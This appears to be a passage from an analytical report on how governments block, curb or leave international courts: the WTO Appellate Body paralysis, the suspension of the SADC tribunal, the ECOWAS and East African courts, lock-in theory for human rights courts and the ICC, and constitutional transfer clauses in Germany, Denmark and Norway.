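| | GATT | WTO, 1995–2019 | WTO since December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the accused stop a panel? | Yes, for most of the period | No, only delay it once | No, only delay it once |
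| Can the loser stop a ruling? | Yes, by objecting | No | Yes, by appealing |
| Can the loser stop retaliation? | Yes | No | Yes, by appealing before members adopt the ruling |

By September 2026 governments had made 25 such appeals, four of them in the previous year, according to a WTO official quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). According to the same article, many losing parties have chosen not to appeal, so that their cases could move forward.

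At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the United States appealed a ruling that some clean-energy tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act broke WTO rules, in a case brought by China. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that at the same meeting the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time. A few months earlier, the European Union and Indonesia had both appealed a ruling on steel duties, although the EU had asked Indonesia several times to accept arbitration instead.

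WTO members have brought about eight new cases a year since the paralysis began, down from about 23 before it, though the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, insists that the system still works. Jennifer Hillman, a former Appellate Body member, told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that there had been nearly 600 cases since 1995. Members have brought 55 since the paralysis began, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). The paralysis is unlikely to be the only reason for the decline, since governments have also turned away from trade law in other ways, but a government has less to gain from bringing a case that the loser can freeze.

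Negative consensus also works as designed when nobody appeals. In late 2025, members authorized the EU to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives, according to a WTO summary in SUFE Academic Newsletter, *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*.

### Appeals among the willing

Members who wanted to keep a right of appeal got around the blockade by using Article 25 of the 1994 rules. It lets two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree, and retaliation can follow an arbitrator's award just as it can follow a ruling. The award takes effect without adoption by the members, so the losing government cannot block it.

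On 30 April 2020 the EU, China, Brazil, Canada and others notified the WTO of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) (European Commission, *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective* (2020)). Its participants agree in advance to take appeals against one another to arbitration. Three arbitrators from a standing pool hear each case and must finish within 90 days unless the parties allow more time. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn 2023) describes the process after its first award, which settled a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen chips.

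Britain joined the MPIA in 2025, citing "no immediate prospect" of ending the impasse, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025). In March 2026, Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) listed 34 participants. These account for 61 of the WTO's 166 members, because the list counts the EU once but its 27 states are also WTO members. The United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea were not participants.

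The arrangement meets several American complaints, especially about deadlines, but it binds only governments that want an appeal court. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (2025), Sumana and the former Appellate Body member Van den Bossche hope that it will eventually cover all WTO members, and they expect the original body to stay out of action for years.

### The blockade in 2026

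The WTO's ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026 and failed to agree. Brazil and Turkey used the consensus rule against the United States by blocking a longer ban on customs duties for digital transmissions. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), USTR complained that two members had stopped what 164 wanted, and that the failure had also stalled a reform agenda led by Washington. The United States itself blocked the majority each month on the Appellate Body, where its objection defeated a proposal from 130 members.

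Talks on reforming dispute settlement began in June. According to Kanth (2026), in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*, the United States told other members that repeating the request for appointments achieved nothing and that it would not restore a body "with all of its fundamental problems". McLoone (2026) reported that the United States blocked appointments for the hundredth time on 25 September.

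The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) summarizes the meeting of 24 November. Colombia, now speaking for 132 members, asked for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. The United States refused again, citing the 56 examples of overreach from 2000 to 2019 that it had presented in October. It also objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, but if it wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that has no members to hear the case.

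### Overreach, China or design?

The United States attributes its blockade to judicial overreach. A Senate committee raised that concern in 2002, the Obama administration acted on it in 2016, and the Biden administration continued the blockade. The United States was right that the Appellate Body missed its deadlines. But overreach cannot explain why it rejected a draft that conceded so many of its points. USTR wrote that it wished to explain the problem, "not dictate solutions", so other governments had no American proposal to accept.

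China's rise partly explains the US campaign against the Appellate Body, because it made the body's rulings harder for Washington to accept. Three of the six legal errors that USTR listed concern state-owned companies or duties on imports from economies like China's. The paralysis also protected American policy towards China. In September 2020 a panel ruled against the tariffs the United States had imposed on Chinese goods under Section 301, and the next month the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear the case. But the campaign began before the tariffs, and the dispute over zeroing had mostly been with allies such as the EU, Japan, Canada and Mexico.

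Neither grievance would have closed the Appellate Body if members could have appointed judges by majority vote. The United States would then have had to disobey rulings and face retaliation, or leave the WTO, an idea that never won more than 86 votes in the House. Refusing appointments was far easier because it required no vote in Congress, gave nobody a right to retaliate, and could end whenever the United States chose. The United States could also act alone, whereas the heads of government who stripped a southern African court of its powers had to agree among themselves.

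This veto explains why a dispute over case law ended in paralysis, but not why the United States wanted to stop the court, since every other member had the same power and did not use it this way. *Arbitration in the WTO* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020) reports that one American complaint was that negative consensus left no check on the adoption of rulings. That was nearly true of any single ruling, and members also had no practical way to correct the court's reading of a clause. A government that lost repeatedly could therefore either put up with the case law or stop the whole court.

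One idea members discussed in October 2026 was to make panel reports final. Governments could then no longer block a report by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case, and rulings would again be automatic, but a government that lost to a badly reasoned report would have no way to appeal it.

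## Three African regional courts that governments tried to curb

Zimbabwe blocked appointments to a court in southern Africa, which never recovered, years before the United States used the same method to stop the WTO's Appellate Body. Kenya and The Gambia also tried to punish regional courts for rulings against them, but Kenya only partly succeeded and The Gambia failed. *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) compares the three attempts, drawing on more than 50 interviews with officials, judges, lawyers and others.

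All three courts belonged to regional economic communities, and individuals and campaign groups could sue governments in them directly. A government could escape a court's jurisdiction only by leaving the whole community. Members changed the courts' powers by consensus, at least in practice. Many of these governments had little respect for judges at home, so they might have been expected to agree quickly to curb the regional courts.

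### Southern Africa: a tribunal without judges

Several of the fifteen countries then in the Southern African Development Community (SADC) preferred mediation and arbitration to a court, but European donors doubted that the region could integrate without something stronger. The members therefore adopted a tribunal modelled on the European Court of Justice.

Its first major case came from Michael Campbell, a white farmer whose land the Zimbabwean government intended to seize under President Robert Mugabe's redistribution programme. Zimbabwe had amended its constitution to allow such seizures without compensation and to bar its own courts from hearing disputes about them. Campbell went to the tribunal in 2007, and 77 other farmers joined him. After the judges ordered Zimbabwe to let him stay on his land for the time being, Mugabe's supporters kidnapped and beat him.

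On 28 November 2008 the tribunal held that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to justice, discriminated against them by race and failed to compensate them fairly. The finding on race was the most controversial. The judges accepted that redistribution might be legitimate if poor and landless people received the farms, but found that most had gone to members of the ruling party. One judge disagreed with the finding on race, reasoning that any land reform would mainly affect whites because they owned most of the farmland. Alter and colleagues think a ruling limited to access to justice would have been a mostly symbolic victory for the farmers.

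Mugabe called the case "absolute nonsense" and ignored the judgment. In June 2009 the tribunal found Zimbabwe in contempt and reported it to the Summit, SADC's council of heads of state and government. The Summit could impose sanctions for persistent non-compliance, but it had never done so. Zimbabwe's justice minister, Patrick Chinamasa, then argued in a 42-page memorandum that the tribunal did not legally exist because too few members had ratified its founding protocol. Lorand Bartels, a Cambridge lawyer who reviewed the question for SADC, rejected the argument in 2011, but by then it had gained Zimbabwe almost two years of delay.

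Zimbabwe used the time to deprive the tribunal of judges. Appointing or renewing a judge required every member's consent. In August 2010 the Summit ordered a review of the tribunal. It did not renew the expiring terms of five judges or replace the Zimbabwean judge, whom Mugabe had withdrawn in 2009. The four remaining judges were too few to accept new cases. Mugabe's government told the press that the Summit had suspended the tribunal, but SADC's executive secretary denied this. A communiqué in May 2011 referred to a moratorium on cases as if the leaders had already agreed to one. It is unclear whether they ever formally did, because SADC has not released the minutes.

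In 2012 justice ministers from the region proposed a compromise that would still have let individuals sue but barred the tribunal from hearing human rights cases until there was a further agreement. The draft also confirmed that the tribunal's earlier judgments remained valid. Mugabe rejected it. By mid-2013 the last contracts of judges and staff had run out, so the other governments had to accept his terms or have no tribunal. In August 2014 nine leaders signed a new protocol that confined the tribunal to disputes between states and let any member withdraw from its jurisdiction on twelve months' notice.

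South Africa's Constitutional Court let Campbell's lawyers enforce one of the tribunal's awards against property that Zimbabwe owned in South Africa, and Zimbabwe paid about $20,000 to keep it.

### South Africa's president loses in his own court

Jacob Zuma, then South Africa's president, was one of the nine signatories. The Law Society of South Africa (LSSA), which represents the country's lawyers, and six dispossessed landowners sued him. In *Law Society of South Africa and Others v President of the Republic* (2018), South Africa's Constitutional Court held that Zuma had acted unlawfully, irrationally and unconstitutionally, both by helping to suspend the tribunal and by signing the protocol. It ordered the president to withdraw the signature.

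Much of the reasoning concerned procedure. Amending the SADC treaty, which created the tribunal, takes the support of three-quarters of the members, or twelve of fifteen. The new protocol needed only ten. The leaders had therefore chosen an easier way to remove the tribunal's most important power than the treaty allowed. Dissolving a SADC institution also needed three-quarters, and the judges thought that a tribunal without judges or individual complaints was effectively dissolved.

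The government objected that the case was premature because a signature does not bind South Africa until Parliament approves the treaty. No state had yet ratified the protocol. The judges replied that a state must not act against the purpose of a treaty it has signed, even before approving it, so South Africa would already have had to oppose any new complaint by an individual. Parliament could only accept or reject the text, and after more than four years the executive had still not submitted it.

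The judges also held that the president could not sign away a right of access to justice that the constitution protects, and that even Parliament could not ratify the protocol while the Bill of Rights and the unamended treaty still contained that right. This is the most far-reaching part of the judgment, because it makes it much harder for Parliament to give up an international remedy it once accepted by resolution. The judges rejected the applicants' argument that the president had a duty to consult the public before signing.

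National courts and parliaments have usually been a means of resisting international enforcement. In this case, a national court stopped its own government from dismantling a regional court. But the ruling came eight years after the tribunal had lost its quorum, and the national court could not appoint judges to it. Zuma's successor, Cyril Ramaphosa, withdrew the signature in 2019. The tribunal had still not reopened by the end of 2025.

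### East Africa: seventeen days

In 2006, the East African Community's three members were Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Each was supposed to elect representatives to a regional legislature, but Kenya instead divided its seats among the parties in its parliament. Opposition politicians sued. On 27 November 2006, in its first contested case against a government, the East African Court of Justice barred officials from recognizing Kenya's nominees until it had decided the case.

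Kenya first wanted to abolish the court, but Uganda and Tanzania refused. It then threatened to accuse the two Kenyan judges of corruption unless they stepped aside. The judges refused, and the government had to apologize over one of them because it had praised him when he resigned from his post in Kenya.

Kenya's third attempt to curb the court worked. The day after the order, ministers called for a study of the court's jurisdiction, and within three days the presidents had backed changes to the treaty. Kenya's attorney general drafted the amendments and then chaired the meeting that finalized them. All three states had adopted them by 13 December, and the presidents endorsed them the next day while attending an unrelated meeting, seventeen days after the order.

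The amendments added an appeal chamber, created new grounds for suspending or removing judges, and put some matters under national jurisdiction alone. They also gave private parties two months to challenge a government's action. Kenya still lost the case. The court confirmed its order in March 2007, Uganda and Tanzania again declined to help, and in May the Kenyan parliament changed its rules and held a proper election.

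The East African Law Society, which represents the region's lawyers, challenged the amendments because the governments had consulted nobody outside government. In August 2008 the court agreed that this had broken the treaty but let the amendments stand, reasoning that the breach had not been deliberate and was unlikely to happen again. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the governments' haste in December 2006. The judges may have concluded that the governments would not undo the amendments whatever the court ruled.

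The court has since heard many human rights complaints, although the treaty gave it that jurisdiction only through a later protocol, which members have never adopted. The two-month filing limit has restrained the court more than the threats to its judges have. In 2023 the lower chamber dismissed a challenge to an oil pipeline from Uganda to Tanzania because the campaigners had filed too late.

### West Africa: The Gambia finds no allies

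The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) gave its court much wider powers. Since 2005 anyone in a member state has been able to bring a human rights complaint without first going through national courts. In June 2008 the court found The Gambia responsible for detaining and torturing a journalist, Ebrima Manneh, and ordered his release and $100,000 in damages. A second journalist, Musa Saidykhan, had escaped abroad and could describe his own torture.

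After the court rejected its objections to Saidykhan's case, President Yahya Jammeh's government asked ECOWAS in September 2009 to limit the court's powers. Under the proposal, complainants would have to exhaust domestic remedies and then sue within twelve months. The court could apply only human rights treaties that the accused state had ratified, and could not hear anonymous complaints or cases pending before another international body. Its rulings would be open to appeal.

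Other international courts have similar rules, and most governments could have defended these proposals in public. But The Gambia had never ratified the UN convention against torture, and Jammeh controlled the judges in the national courts, where his critics would have had to exhaust their remedies first. Eleven organizations made these points in a joint statement. Lawyers in the ECOWAS secretariat had already alerted rights groups, and two of the groups asked the court for an emergency order to stop the amendments. A committee of legal experts from the member states advised against the changes, and the justice ministers agreed a week later. Accounts differ on whether the ministers were unanimous, voted nine to six or never had to vote because The Gambia withdrew its proposals.

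The other members had several reasons to refuse. They had given the court its human rights powers only four years earlier, and its 2008 ruling against Niger for tolerating slavery had won praise abroad. Nobody wanted to defend torture, and The Gambia was small and had few allies. But Alter and colleagues doubt that its weakness decided the outcome. The court had also ruled against other governments, and many pending cases were against Nigeria, the strongest member, which might have welcomed some limits on the court. In 2013 an ECOWAS meeting recommended an appeals body, one of The Gambia's proposals, as an improvement.

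Jammeh's government ignored both judgments. The court kept its powers, but it lost jurisdiction over Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger when the three countries, all under military rule, left ECOWAS in January 2025. They had complained mainly about the sanctions and the threat of force that followed their coups, not about the court.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | The Gambia | Kenya | Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|
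| What was the ruling about? | Torture of a journalist | Choice of regional legislators | Seizure of white-owned farms |
| How long before members decided? | 16 months | 17 days | 45 months |
| Did lawyers and campaign groups take part? | Yes | No | Mostly shut out |
| What happened to the court? | It kept its powers | It lost some powers | It stopped working |

All three communities worked by consensus, so that rule alone cannot explain the differences. It protects a court's existing powers, because any friendly government can refuse to change them, as Uganda and Tanzania did when Kenya wanted to abolish the East African court. But judges' terms end whether or not governments agree, so requiring consensus for appointments helps a court's opponents. The ECOWAS court's protocol keeps judges in office until their successors arrive, which carried the court through a delay of several years in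 new appointments. SADC's protocol had no provision on this.

Alter and colleagues give most weight to the secretariats (each community's permanent staff) and organized lawyers. ECOWAS officials followed the consultation rules and gave campaigners notice of meetings. East African officials apparently did not object to Kenya's rushed meetings or tell outside groups about them. SADC's secretariat at first worked for a compromise, but later refused to pay judges' travel costs and, according to several interviewees, helped Zimbabwe misreport what the Summit had decided.

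The lawyers' groups also differed in strength. The East African Law Society has its office in Arusha, where the court sits, and lawyers must pay dues to it when they renew their licences. The SADC Lawyers Association relied on volunteers and on national bar associations that often paid late. Its office moved between two countries, neither of which hosted the tribunal. Groups with foreign funding therefore did much of the campaigning, and Mugabe could dismiss them as fronts for the West.

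In the East African case, the strongest of the lawyers' groups learned of the amendments too late to stop them, which shows how little good organization achieves without notice. Three cases are also too few to separate these factors from Mugabe's prestige as a liberation leader or from the bitterness over land. The SADC record suggests that the appointment rule mattered more than Alter and colleagues allow. The region's justice ministers repeatedly backed proposals that kept individual complaints, but Zimbabwe could outlast them because the tribunal was losing its judges. A clause keeping judges in office would have removed that advantage, though the Summit could still have stopped paying them.

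### How often governments attack courts, and who does it

Most hostility towards international courts never goes as far as it did in these three cases. Alter and colleagues found that most supposed backlashes amount to angry speeches or ideas that nobody pursues, and that the great majority of treaty revisions have widened courts' powers.

*Populism and Backlashes against International Courts* (Voeten, 2019) has the most systematic count. It includes only formal attempts to curb a court, such as concrete reform proposals, blocked appointments, withdrawals and credible threats to withdraw. It lists 28 episodes since 1990, against eleven courts and systems of arbitration. Six of them concern treaties that let foreign investors take a state to arbitration. *Backlash against International Courts* (Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch, 2018) defines backlash more narrowly, as criticism that leads to major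 institutional reform or closes the court. It classes government attempts to influence a court's future rulings as pushback. The Gambia's campaign is in Voeten's count but would probably not qualify as backlash under the narrower definition, because it failed.

Voeten attributes 18 of the 28 episodes to populist leaders, who claim to speak for a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. International courts often protect property owners and unpopular minorities. When a court rules for a group that a populist leader already campaigns against, the leader can win support by attacking the court as well as the ruling. Mugabe fits this pattern well, as he had replaced judges at home who obstructed land seizures before he turned on the tribunal. The cost of rulings explains less of these episodes, because Mexico has lost large investment cases without leaving the system.

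The evidence that populism is a cause is weaker than the figure of 18 out of 28 suggests. Voeten calls the figure purely descriptive, since the list leaves out populist leaders who left courts alone. Three Latin American presidents, Hugo Chávez, Rafael Correa and Evo Morales, account for eight of the 18 episodes. If each government is counted once, 12 of 22 were populist. In the three African cases, Voeten classes Mugabe and Jammeh as populists but not Kenya's president, Mwai Kibaki, who had more success in curbing a court than Jammeh did.

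According to a summary of a book on the African cases, published by the British International Studies Association (BISA), the usual emphasis on sovereignty "obscures a great deal". After the Cold War, African governments joined all kinds of international institutions to look like champions of law and to head off pressure from donors. Some of these shallow commitments later had unexpected effects. One example is SADC's tribunal, which several members had not wanted. Its founders accepted outside judges with little thought about what the judges might decide.

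Voeten thinks populist leaders are better at leaving courts than at changing them, because reform needs allies and populists in different countries often want different things. Withdrawal has remained more common than reform. Rwanda had already stopped individuals from suing it at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights when Voeten wrote, and Tanzania, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia have since done the same.

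## Governments that bind their successors: human rights courts and the International Criminal Court

Unlike the founders of southern Africa's tribunal, some governments have accepted an outside court because they expected it to rule against governments, and hoped it would restrict their successors rather than themselves. Political scientists call this lock-in. A government that fears a coup, or an election victory by a party hostile to democracy, may willingly give up some control in return for judges whom its successors cannot dismiss.

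### Who wanted a European court of human rights

Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) bases the lock-in argument on the European Convention on Human Rights. Members of the Council of Europe, which ten states founded in 1949, negotiated the convention over the following year, and it took effect in 1953. They disagreed most about whether every member must accept the rulings of an independent court and whether individuals could bring complaints against their own government. Moravcsik counted a government as supporting enforcement only if it wanted both to be compulsory.

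| | Wanted both to be compulsory | Opposed, or abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies since some point between 1920 and 1950 | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Democracies since before 1920 | Belgium | Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| Not yet stable democracies | None | Greece, Turkey |

Belgium changed sides late in the talks, and West Germany took part without a vote. Even so, the pattern does not fit the usual explanations of human rights treaties well. Great powers did not impose the court, since the United States was absent and Britain resisted it. The oldest democracies did not persuade the others to accept their values, since most of these older democracies opposed compulsory enforcement. Empires do not explain the split either, because France and Belgium had colonies, as Britain and the Netherlands did.

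The new democracies had recent memories of losing their freedom. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's main French advocate, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if the murder of the opposition politician Giacomo Matteotti had led to an international trial. Mussolini and Hitler had both initially come to power by constitutional means, and the Communists were now the largest party in France. Few delegates expected foreign governments to step in if a member slid into tyranny. The delegates hoped that a finding from abroad would alert judges, voters and opposition parties at home while they could still act.

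British ministers had no such fear about their own country. The Foreign Office told the cabinet that the European Convention on Human Rights agreed with British law except in "a small number of comparatively trivial cases", yet officials worried that "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type" would sue. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told his negotiators to veto compulsory individual petitions even if no other country did. Britain signed to strengthen democracy on the Continent against communism, but only after the negotiators had made both the court and individual petitions optional. It also sought a right to withdraw on six months' notice, because the lord chancellor foresaw that a future government might have to accept the court.

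The court opened in 1959, after eight states had accepted its jurisdiction. Governments' later choices fit the argument less well than their statements in 1950. Sweden, an opponent in 1950, was the first to allow individual petitions, in 1952, and Denmark followed a year later. Italy waited until 1973. France did not ratify the convention until 1974 and allowed petitions only from 1981. The war in Algeria gave French governments good reason to put off outside scrutiny, whatever their delegates had wanted in Strasbourg. Fifteen states are also a small sample. Moravcsik accepts that lock-in cannot be the main reason the system grew stronger, since European governments agreed to more of it as their democracies became more secure.

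### When lock-in pays

The argument can be put as an inequality. Let p be the chance that a hostile successor replaces the government, L the loss that the treaty would then prevent, and C the cost of being bound while in office. The government should accept if

p × L > C.

Suppose an insecure government sees a 30 per cent chance of a hostile successor that would do damage worth 100 on some common scale. The treaty would prevent 40 of that damage, and the government would lose 5 by being bound. The expected benefit is 0.30 × 40 = 12, so the government accepts. A secure government sees a 2 per cent chance of such a successor. Its expected benefit is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, so it refuses even if it would lose only 3 by being bound. Britain was roughly in the secure government's position in 1950, when its officials thought it would suffer less from the convention than other countries would.

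Dividing C by L gives the lowest chance of replacement at which a government should sign. For the insecure government, that threshold is 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5 per cent. The result depends heavily on how well the treaty holds under the successor. If the successor could ignore most rulings, so that the treaty prevented damage of only 5, the benefit would fall to 1.5 and even the insecure government should refuse.

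The inequality can also hold for governments that are not democratic. Moravcsik applies the same logic to the Holy Alliance, in which nineteenth-century monarchs cooperated against liberalism, and to the communist governments that joined the Warsaw Pact partly to protect themselves from their own people. He also cites Mexico, which won few economic concessions in its free trade agreement with the United States and Canada but made its market reforms harder to reverse.

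### Who joined the International Criminal Court

Later research has tested the argument on many more states, with mixed results. Leaders in new democracies are often tempted to roll back reforms, so their promises are hard to believe. Mansfield and Pevehouse, in *Democratization and International Organizations*, argue that these leaders join international organizations to make their promises more believable. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, add that human rights institutions differ in how much control members give up, and that new democracies can show they are serious by giving up more control. But Simmons, in *Why Commit?*, found little evidence of democratic lock-in across the six main UN human rights treaties, though she still thought it a persuasive account of the European system. One likely reason is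 that the UN treaties have no court whose rulings bind the parties, so joining them does little to bind later governments.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague is a stricter test. It tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes when their own country is unwilling or unable to do so. States that join its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, accept this in advance, may not attach reservations and cannot claim immunity for a head of state. The prosecutor can open a case without a government's request.

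Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, asked why a government with a violent recent past would risk joining the court. They argue that it wants to convince rebels and its own public that it has given up atrocities, and cannot do so through domestic courts that people don't trust. They followed 189 countries from 1998 to 2007 and estimated how likely a country that had not yet ratified the Rome Statute was to do so each quarter. The hazard ratios compare each group with non-democracies that had no civil war between 1990 and 1997. A ratio of 2 means twice the chance of ratifying in any quarter.

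| Group | Hazard ratio | Share ratifying within nine years, if the comparison group's chance is 1 per cent a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Non-democracies, no recent civil war | 1 | 30% |
| Democracies, no recent civil war | 12.64 | 99% |
| Non-democracies, recent civil war | 2.83 | 64% |
| Democracies, recent civil war | 0.37 | 12% |

The 1 per cent is an invented figure used to illustrate the ratios. Simmons and Danner attribute the low figure in the last row to the elections, free press and courts that already hold democratic leaders to account, which leave them little to gain from joining the International Criminal Court. The size of the effects depends on the measure. When they sorted countries by the rule of law instead of democracy, the ratio for peaceful, law-abiding states fell to 2.62, slightly below the 2.70 for violent states with weak law.

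This is evidence that governments bind themselves, whereas lock-in means binding their successors. Simmons and Danner also tested whether governments joined for that purpose. If they did, unstable and transitional regimes with a recent civil war should have been more likely to join than stable ones, but they were not. Domestic procedure had a clearer effect. A country that needed a constitutional amendment was about 60 per cent less likely to ratify in any given quarter.

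In *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* (2013), Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin dispute the central finding. They agree that peaceful democracies, which can comply easily, are the most likely to join, but they found that violent non-democracies with weak legal systems tend to stay out. The disagreement is therefore about the governments that would give up the most by joining. Governments explained their decisions in phrases about justice and peace that fit either view, so their public statements do not settle the matter.

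### Binding oneself or binding others

The philosopher Jon Elster made the idea of self-binding famous in 1979 with the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster largely gave up the comparison for constitutions because he had come to accept, with some reservations, a Norwegian historian's remark that people in politics try to bind others and never themselves. Lock-in fits that remark well, since the government that signs bears some of the sovereignty cost but signs in order to restrain its opponents.

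The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected on moral grounds in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew that any order he gave under the Sirens' spell would be a mistake, but a later majority that reads a right differently may simply have a reasonable opinion of its own. Waldron compares this majority to a believer who locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key, then has honest doubts and wants to read them again. It is far from clear that the friend should refuse. Judges also differ from the ropes that held Ulysses, because they make new decisions that the people who appointed them never considered.

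Waldron's objection is weakest when the successor would abolish elections, as Teitgen feared, and leave later majorities no say. It is much stronger when the "hostile" successor is an ordinary opposition party with different views on property or policing. The negotiators of 1950 partly anticipated this problem. Social Democrats made sure that property rights would not stop the state from intervening in the economy, Christian Democrats protected private choice in education and religion, and the final text kept only the least controversial rights. Binding commitments that both government and opposition accept do less harm to later voters, but they also give the government less protection.

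In 2008, Karen Alter distinguished between governments giving a court power over themselves and giving it power over others. The ICC looks much more like the second. Simmons and Danner conclude that the rich, peaceful states that led its design were creating an institution for other people. When Uganda referred its civil war to the court, the prosecutor promised to examine both sides, but the arrest warrants named only rebel commanders.

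Recent members also joined with other countries' conduct in mind. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, counted 125 members in March 2025. The newest, Armenia and Ukraine, had both been attacked by a neighbour outside the court. Ukraine used an article of the statute that lets a new member refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals for seven years. This protected its own soldiers while still allowing the court to prosecute Russians, which is close to the opposite of a government binding itself.

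### Governments that tried to leave

If lock-in works, a hostile successor should find it hard to leave. Greece's military regime was the first to try. Army officers seized power in April 1967, and that September Denmark, Norway and Sweden, followed by the Netherlands, brought complaints under the European convention. The commission that examined the complaints found that the regime tortured prisoners and that no emergency justified suspending rights. On 12 December 1969, as the other members of the Council of Europe prepared to vote on suspending Greece, its foreign minister announced that the country was leaving. The regime fell in 1974 after its disastrous intervention in Cyprus, and Greece rejoined within months.

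The convention failed to protect Greek democracy, but Greece is a poor test of lock-in because its government had opposed compulsory enforcement in 1950 and had accepted neither option since. Only other states could take complaints to Strasbourg on behalf of Greeks.

The Philippines accepted the ICC in full in 2011. In March 2018, a month after the prosecutor began a preliminary examination of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs, Duterte announced that the country would leave, and it left a year later. Under the statute, a state that leaves keeps the obligations it incurred as a member. In March 2025, after Duterte had fallen out with his successor, Philippine police arrested him and the government sent him to The Hague. The country's treaty obligations survived the withdrawal, but Duterte was brought before the court only because a later government chose to hand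 him over.

Hungary's case is more unusual because Viktor Orbán, the prime minister who wanted to leave the court, had signed the Rome Statute in 1999, during his first term. In April 2025 he received the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, despite an ICC warrant for Netanyahu's arrest, and Orbán's government announced that Hungary would leave. In July the court's judges found that Hungary had broken its duty to arrest Netanyahu, though they could not impose a penalty. According to Censor.net's *Hungarian Parliament has revoked country’s withdrawal from International Criminal Court*, Hungary had ratified the statute but never changed its laws to implement it.

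Hungary's withdrawal from the court was due to take effect on 2 June 2026. Orbán lost power that spring, and the new parliament cancelled the withdrawal on 27 May. The vote was 133 to 37, with five abstentions, and split largely on party lines (Associated Press, *Hungary's parliament votes to remain a member of the International Criminal Court*, 2026). Pala (2026) reports in *Hungarian parliament approves law to remain in International Criminal Court* that members used an exceptional procedure.

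In 2017, The Gambia's new president withdrew the notice to leave the International Criminal Court that his predecessor, Yahya Jammeh, had given the year before. South Africa also cancelled its notice in 2017, after a national court held that the government could not leave without parliament's approval. Burundi had neither a change of government nor an independent court, and it left that October. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger declared in September 2025 that they were leaving at once, although the Rome Statute requires a year's notice.

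The notice period mattered a great deal in these cases. It gave Orbán's opponents time to win an election before the exit became final, though it did not stop him from refusing to arrest Netanyahu. It helps little where the opposition cannot win an election or a court case within a year.

### A lock that nobody could open

A treaty without an exit would protect a government better against its successors, but its sovereignty cost would be higher because the government could not leave if the rulings went badly wrong. Suppose that, for the insecure government in the earlier example, removing the exit doubles the damage the treaty would prevent, from 40 to 80.

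| | Loss prevented (L) | Cost of being bound (C) | Chance of replacement needed (C ÷ L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit allowed | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| No exit, cost rises a little | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| No exit, cost rises a lot | 80 | 20 | 25% |

A permanent commitment attracts more governments only if it increases their protection by a larger proportion than their sovereignty costs. Those costs are likely to grow faster where a court interprets vague rules, because nobody knows in advance what the court will decide. They may grow very little where the rules are few and clear.

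There is no clean historical test of whether states will join a treaty that has a powerful court and no exit. The UN's main treaty on civil and political rights has no exit clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN replied that it could not. More than 170 states have joined, but the committee that oversees the treaty can only express views. The European Union has a powerful court, and it grew from six members to 27 before an exit clause took effect in 2009. But Britain held a referendum on leaving in 1975 and Greenland left in 1985, so members evidently believed they could leave.

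A permanent lock would also be hard to ratify in the countries where it looked most attractive. A party with a 30 per cent chance of taking power usually holds many seats already, and it will vote against a treaty its rivals designed to restrain it. In 1950 the French Communists held more than a quarter of the seats in the National Assembly, too few to block a treaty that needed an ordinary majority but nearly enough to block one that needed two-thirds. Armies hold no seats, so a government that feared a coup would find it easier to get the lock through parliament than one that feared an election.

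## What the German and Irish constitutions allow a state to hand over

The constitution determines how many votes a treaty's opponents need to block it. Many European constitutions have a transfer clause, which lets lawmakers hand state powers to an international body, usually by a larger majority than an ordinary law needs. Ireland has no general clause of this kind, and its voters have instead amended the constitution for one body at a time. Courts in Germany and Ireland have stopped governments from ratifying treaties by a less demanding procedure than the constitution required, and Germany's constitutional court holds that no majority in parliament can give away certain powers.

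### Transfer clauses in four countries

The clauses differ in the recipients they name and the majorities they require. Quotations come from English translations. The Basic Law is Germany's constitution.

| Country and clause | Who may receive powers | How parliament approves |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Article 24 | "international organisations" | An ordinary law |
| Germany, Article 23 | The European Union | A law with the consent of both houses, by two-thirds in each if it changes the substance of the Basic Law |
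| Denmark, section 20 | "international authorities set up by mutual agreement with other states" | Five-sixths of all members, or an ordinary majority followed by a referendum |
| Norway, Article 115 | "an international organisation to which Norway belongs or will belong" | Three-quarters of the votes, with two-thirds of members present |
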